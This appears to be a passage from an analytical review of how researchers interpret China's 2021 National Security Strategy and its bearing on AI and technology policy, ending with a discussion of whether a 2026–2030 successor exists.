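Neican offered the earliest reading, that regime security was Beijing's top priority, and the Politburo's wording supports it. The commentary lists other concerns, from industrial resilience to social stability, but AI appears only in the translation that follows. Neican did not extend its argument to claim that AI worries the Party mainly as a source of forbidden speech, and the readout does not support that claim.

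In *Comprehensive National Security Unleashed* (September 2022), Katja Drinhausen and Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, judged that the unpublished strategy reinforces existing policies. This fits the public evidence well, since most of the readout repeats earlier doctrine. It is less certain that the judgement holds for the full text, which could contain new targets or give ministries new duties that the readout doesn't mention.

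After the 2025 white paper, the same two analysts, Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), counted four additions to the official list of security fields since 2022 in *China Security and Risk Tracker*: finance, food, data and AI. They inferred that the leadership was especially worried about financial stability, feeding the population and technological self-reliance. But the Politburo had named all four fields in November 2021, so the additions reflected concerns the leaders already had. It is also doubtful that the addition of AI reflects a concern with self-reliance, since the Politburo treated the two separately in 2021.

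Two official documents confirm that the strategy exists. Xinhua named it in the headline of its 2021 readout, and the State Council Information Office named it in its white paper on national security. Duchâtel (2025), in *Reading China’s White Paper on National Security in the New Era*, a commentary for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, mistakenly wrote that unofficial information pointed to a five-year strategy from 2021 but that "no official document has confirmed its existence". The commentary appeared one day after the white paper, which mentions the strategy only in its last chapter, so the name was easy to miss.

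### Analysts of Chinese technology policy

*A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), written by Emily Jin for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, does not discuss the 2021 document despite its similar title. The "strategy" is Jin's own arrangement of Chinese policy under three aims: keep existing leads, close gaps and pioneer new fields. Jin starts from the Central National Security Commission's study outline of April 2022, according to which China trailed in some fields, had drawn level in others and led in a few.

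Jin's evidence for each aim comes from industry:

- **Leads:** China dominates world markets for solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries, and in 2023 it installed more solar panels than the United States had in its history.
- **Gaps:** The government has earmarked $142 billion for semiconductors, against $39 billion in the United States. A 2022 directive known as Document 79 sets a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology.
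- **New fields:** Chinese AI companies can draw on large pools of data, and the government's "AI Plus" policy urges every part of the economy to use the technology.

Unlike the Politburo's readout, Document 79 includes a deadline, which supports the idea that the leadership sets firm targets in directives for particular sectors. Jin is also cautious about results. Local favouritism has distorted industrial programmes, and a 2022 analysis of Chinese manufacturers' accounts found little evidence that rising subsidies had made them more productive.

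Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gives the state a larger role. His *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) describes a "Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation" model. Its first version produced nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites under Mao, when China could not obtain the technology abroad. Xi's version applies the same central direction to a much bigger and more commercial economy. According to Cheung, it now rests on the expectation that globalisation is reversing, that a regional war is increasingly likely, and that China will permanently lose access to Western science and technology.

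Cheung cites institutions as evidence for the model. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to set research priorities, bypassing competing ministries. State-owned companies lead about two dozen national consortia that bring together universities, laboratories and private firms. Cheung considers AI, semiconductors and quantum information obvious candidates for a further scheme to combine civilian and military resources.

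The results so far are mixed. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 technologies that foreigners controlled, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14. But a separate Chinese assessment that Cheung cites expected China to still trail the world's leaders in 2030 in integrated circuits, operating systems, industrial software and aircraft engines.

Cheung never mentions the strategy that the Politburo reviewed in 2021. The national security strategy that matters in Cheung's account is the 2017 American one, in which the Trump administration declared great-power competition with China.

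*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) examines who directs the country's AI development. Bartley argues that local governments and companies keep some freedom where commercial motives dominate, while the Party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategically vital. Bartley therefore rejects both the view that development follows a single national plan and the view that provinces go their own way. Bartley cites the 2022 MERICS study but not the National Security Strategy.

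Jin, Cheung and Bartley all treat AI mainly as a technology for China to master, partly because they study industrial policy. Research on industrial policy deals mostly with the AI that planners want to build and doesn't cover the rules on what a chatbot may say.

### What specialists on AI policy use instead

Specialists on Chinese AI policy have made little use of the strategy or its readout. The clearest technology-focused exception is Shen's short news report from the week of the meeting. Shen described biosecurity, cyberspace, data and AI as fields that Beijing considers important for the future, which makes a list of risks sound more like opportunities.

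Specialists usually rely on later and fuller texts than the 2021 readout, which is sensible because the readout covers AI only briefly. DigiChina's *Forum* analysed the Politburo's study session on AI. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng drew on the official study materials for the Central Committee's July 2024 decision, which class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security. The specialist literature therefore offers little support for the claim that the strategy shaped China's AI rules.

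Specialists disagree about what "AI security" means, most clearly over an official slogan demanding that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that senior leaders had used it for years in contexts that suggested national security and China's sovereign control over AI, with little concern for the systems' technical safety. But when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, repeated the slogan in a 2025 essay, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, took this to suggest concern about losing control of AI.

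Chen Yixin's repetition of an old slogan is weak evidence of a new fear. The rest of his essay gives Concordia better evidence. AI is the only technology he names in a paragraph on technological change, and he calls for stronger risk assessment. Yet in the same paragraph he accuses advanced countries of blocking others from catching up. Chen evidently sees AI as both a hazard and a technology to master, so the two readings don't really conflict.

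The strongest evidence that Chinese officials see AI as a threat to Party rule comes from technical standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample questions for testing whether a model meets a national safety standard. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write the questions. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the standards. The questions supplement the standard and are not part of it, but they give companies a good idea of what counts as a safe answer.

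Company practice also suggests that extreme AI risks were not prominent on China's national security agenda. When Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, described its safety work in April 2025, AI Safety in China noted that most of it concerned compliance with Chinese regulations and standards, and that catastrophic risks were missing. Two months earlier, Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University, had argued in a Party-run journal that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. Lu would have had less reason to argue this if those risks had already been prominent there.

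### From strategy to policy

A later measure can match the strategy without resulting from it, because much of the readout's language was already official. Greitens (2021) translated the security passage from the Central Committee's October 2020 communiqué in *Internal Security & Grand Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission ten months before the Politburo meeting. In that passage, the Committee told officials to "carry out the national security strategy", more than a year before the Politburo reviewed the one for 2021–2025. An official who uses that phrase may therefore mean the 2015 Outline or security policy in general.

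The same problem affects the policies that analysts might credit to the strategy:

| Development after the meeting | Earlier step | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect, 2022 | Draft of August 2021 | The internet regulator's existing programme |
| Beijing coordinates the AI industry more closely, from 2022 | Data-centre plan of July 2021 | US technology restrictions; weak results from local efforts |
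| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Draft rules on algorithms, August 2021 | The release of ChatGPT |
| The Party creates the Central Science and Technology Commission, 2023 | Commission for nuclear and missile projects, 1962 | Rivalry with the United States; competing ministries |

Bartley attributes the shift to central coordination, shown in the second row, to American restrictions and to local governments' failure to deliver what the centre wanted. By 2024, China met an estimated 30 percent of its own demand for semiconductors, against a target of 70 percent for 2025. Of the changes in the table, the shift looks most like an effect of the new strategy, because Bartley dates it to 2022, just after the Politburo meeting. But one of the two documents Bartley cites for it dates from July 2021, four months before the meeting.

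The claim is hard to test because the strategy's full text is secret. The readout covers everything from food to frontier regions, so almost any Chinese policy will fit some part of it, and a good fit is weak evidence. With the full text, an analyst could check whether the strategy ordered a measure that ministries had not already planned.

A strategy can matter without containing anything new. China's many ministries, provinces and state companies have conflicting interests, and central leaders can use a strategy document to tell officials which interest should prevail. Legarda and Drinhausen note that officials at every level of the Party and the state must study the holistic security doctrine. Emphasis in central documents can also change behaviour in ways central leaders regret. According to Bartley, the State Council stressed national competitiveness in its 2017 AI plan and said little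 about coordination, and local governments took this as permission to compete with one another. In July 2025 Xi was still criticising their "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

Greitens offers much stronger evidence of such influence than a resemblance between two texts. Officials explicitly cited the 2014 doctrine when they justified new security laws, and leaders of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, said that its old structure was inadequate when they reorganised it. But this evidence concerns the doctrine and the first strategy, and none of the analysts discussed here offers a similar statement linking the 2021 strategy to an AI rule. The reply makes it plausible that the strategy pushed officials in a common direction, but it does not show that any particular measure would have been different without it.

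### Whether there is a successor

The strategy's period ended in December 2025, and analysts had already treated that May's white paper as a guide to what would follow. Duchâtel suggested that it might be the public counterpart of a forthcoming five-year strategy, perhaps for 2026–2031, and thought that the Trump administration's policies would justify an update. The suggestion is reasonable but rests on timing alone. Much of the white paper reports past results, including a low murder rate, fewer serious industrial accidents and a record grain harvest. Legarda and Drinhausen wrote that it "gives good marks for achievement and tells cadres what comes next".

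The most detailed account of security planning for 2026–2030 is an article by Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with direct ties to the Ministry of State Security. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* summarises the article in English. Despite the summary's title, Chen analyses the security framework of the 15th Five-Year Plan and does not announce a new strategy. His article cites China's full-year economic output for 2025, so it dates from 2026.

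Chen Xiangyang believes that challenges now outweigh opportunities, and accuses the United States of waging tariff, technology and resource wars against China. The planners' emphasis on security is meant to correct officials' long-standing habit of putting development first. This supports the argument that high-level documents serve to align priorities, but also suggests that a decade of earlier documents had not been enough.

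In the article, Chen Xiangyang writes that China is moving from follower to front-runner in AI, and lists AI, cyberspace, data and biology among ten emerging security domains. The summary calls the ten "newly designated", but the Politburo had named these four in 2021. Low-altitude security, which concerns drones and other aircraft that fly near the ground, is the one clearly new domain. Political security still takes precedence over all ten. The list is more explicit about AI than the plan's own chapter on the security system.

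Chen Xiangyang describes a "strategy" system as one of four parts of the security apparatus, alongside law, policy and risk control. This suggests that the leadership will keep producing strategies, but it does not show whether one exists for 2026–2030.

No readout of such a strategy had come to light by early December 2026. Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) mentions "major national strategies" and "security capacity in key areas", but in a sentence on macroeconomic policy, next to subsidies for replacing old equipment and consumer goods. Neither phrase refers to a new security strategy.

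The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the Politburo has not approved a successor, because Xinhua reported its meetings on both the 2015 Outline and the 2021 strategy. The Politburo reviewed the 2021 strategy in the eleventh month of the period it covered, and a successor on the same schedule would have appeared in November 2026. However, a delay of a few weeks means little. The gap of almost seven years between the first two documents does not suggest a fixed cycle, and the Politburo could also approve a strategy without announcing it.
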